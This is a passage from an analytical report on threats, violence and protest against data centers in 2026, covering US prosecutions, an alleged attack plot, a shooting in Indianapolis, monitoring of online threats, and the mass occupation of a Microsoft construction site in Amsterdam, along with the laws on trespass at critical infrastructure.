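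| Threats to the family of a spokesman for the Stratos project in Utah | One man sentenced to two years' probation | Direct |
| Online threats to a developer in Imperial County, California | One man charged with a felony | Direct |

Only the Utah case is known to have reached sentencing (KSL's *Man gets probation for threatening family of man involved in Stratos*). The claims in the other prosecutions are still allegations. The Imperial County defendant, a 22-year-old from El Centro, was in jail on $20,000 bail when the county announced his arrest, and officials did not say what he had written (MCAC's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*). Without his words, it is hard for outsiders to judge the case under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), which requires prosecutors to show that a speaker at least recklessly ignored the chance that others would take the words as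 a threat of violence.

The June plot would have been by far the deadliest. Authorities say the group planned to set off explosive drones over the crowd and shoot people as they fled, according to Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek story. The mother of a 19-year-old suspect had called the police four days before the event and, prosecutors say, told them her son had joined an online group with grievances about government corruption, the Jeffrey Epstein files and data centers using up communities' water. The group's alleged targets were spectators and senior officials, not data centers, so if the charges are true, this was political violence by people who also disliked data centers.

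The shooting in Indianapolis is better evidence of violence over a data center, because of the note and the vote. Nobody was hurt. Moneywise reported that Gibson slept through the aftermath and found the bullet holes hours later. In a statement quoted by Heatmap, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, blamed opponents' "increasingly heated and false language". Its co-chairs, former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves, could not have known who fired the shots, because nobody had been caught.

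Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who wrote an April study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, expects local officials to face more attacks. He argues that as company executives hire guards, attackers turn to people with public home addresses and no security. He is plainly right that officials are exposed, but the claim that attackers are switching targets needs more evidence, because the attack on Altman's home came four days after the one on Gibson's.

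Threats can also drive people out of public life without any violence. Jennifer Zink, Saline Township's treasurer, told a board meeting in May that she couldn't take the threats anymore. She was threatened even though her board had voted against the data center before the developer sued.

The widest evidence on threats comes from *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) by the Soufan Center, a research group that tracks political violence. The center collected posts about data centers, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. It found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of all the opposition it recorded. Direct threats of violence were mostly against buildings and equipment. Much of the other threatening language looked like rhetoric, such as posts that used words like "arson" without naming a particular place. The center also saw opposition surge from April 2026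 and warned that stories about bad water or lost homes could radicalize some people.

Lawful protest is far more common than violence. Reuters reported 142 protests on a single Saturday in July, while the table lists two physical attacks and one alleged plot for the whole first half of the year. Of those three, only the Indianapolis shooting was clearly about a data center. Event counts are a crude measure of danger, because one shooting can frighten more officials than a hundred rallies, and officials may never report many of the threats they receive. But these counts do not support treating protest itself as an early sign of violence, as the Philadelphia analysts did.

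The two attacks and the alleged plot also do little to justify heavier penalties for trespass at data centers. The attacks were on private homes, and the alleged plot was against a sports event. Critical infrastructure trespass laws would not have covered any of them, and prosecutors already have laws against murder conspiracies, arson and threats. Better security for council members would address the harm that has occurred. The case for tougher laws at the sites themselves rests on threats made online, and it would become stronger if someone carried one out.

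### The occupation in Amsterdam

The data center protest that came closest to a pipeline-style protest in 2026 was in Amsterdam. On November 6, several hundred protesters broke into the site in the west of the city where Microsoft is building a data center. Some climbed onto the roof and set off colored smoke. The city has banned new data centers until at least 2030, so this one presumably already had approval.

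Geef Tegengas, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels through disruption, had called for the occupation. It says the site will use as much electricity as all of Amsterdam's households and delay the building of 30,000 homes. The occupation was one of about a dozen actions across Europe that weekend, according to *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026). More than 100 groups supported the campaign, which calls for a Europe-wide moratorium on new data centers.

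Police had stopped some of the protesters on the way, taken tools they believed were for breaking in, and let the people continue to the designated protest area (Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*). At the site, riot police pushed the occupiers back with shields and told them through a megaphone to leave or risk arrest. Some left. Officers arrested the rest on suspicion of trespass and took them to a cell complex in three city buses, while about 50 supporters from another group, Fossielvrij, stood outside the fence (Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026)).

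Police arrested 218 demonstrators at the data center, more than the first estimate of 150 to 200. That was almost six times the number of arrests Futurism had counted in the United States in seven months. All 218 were free by Saturday afternoon, and only one had spent the night in a cell, according to Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026).

Police say the protesters forced their way in and damaged the site, and that some were carrying items probably stolen from it. The data center's operator is filing a criminal complaint for trespass, vandalism and burglary. Microsoft told the Dutch public broadcaster that it respected peaceful protest but did not condone breaking the law or endangering people. Dutch prosecutors can still bring charges after the protesters' release, but none appear to be public yet.

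Dutch police applied ordinary trespass law to a mass occupation that allegedly involved force, and released almost everyone the same day. In Imperial County, a man who had cheered at a meeting needed a $5,000 bond to leave jail. If the Dutch occupation had taken place in Louisiana, everyone who entered through the fence could have faced up to five years in prison, provided a court counted the site as critical infrastructure.

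Some European activists expect more actions like this. The day after the occupation, more than 130 people met in Berlin to connect local groups that oppose data centers. Turki reports that people who use blockades and sabotage exchanged experiences there with people who work through council meetings. American opponents have mostly worked through council meetings, and as long as that continues, prosecutors will have few chances to test the infrastructure laws on them.
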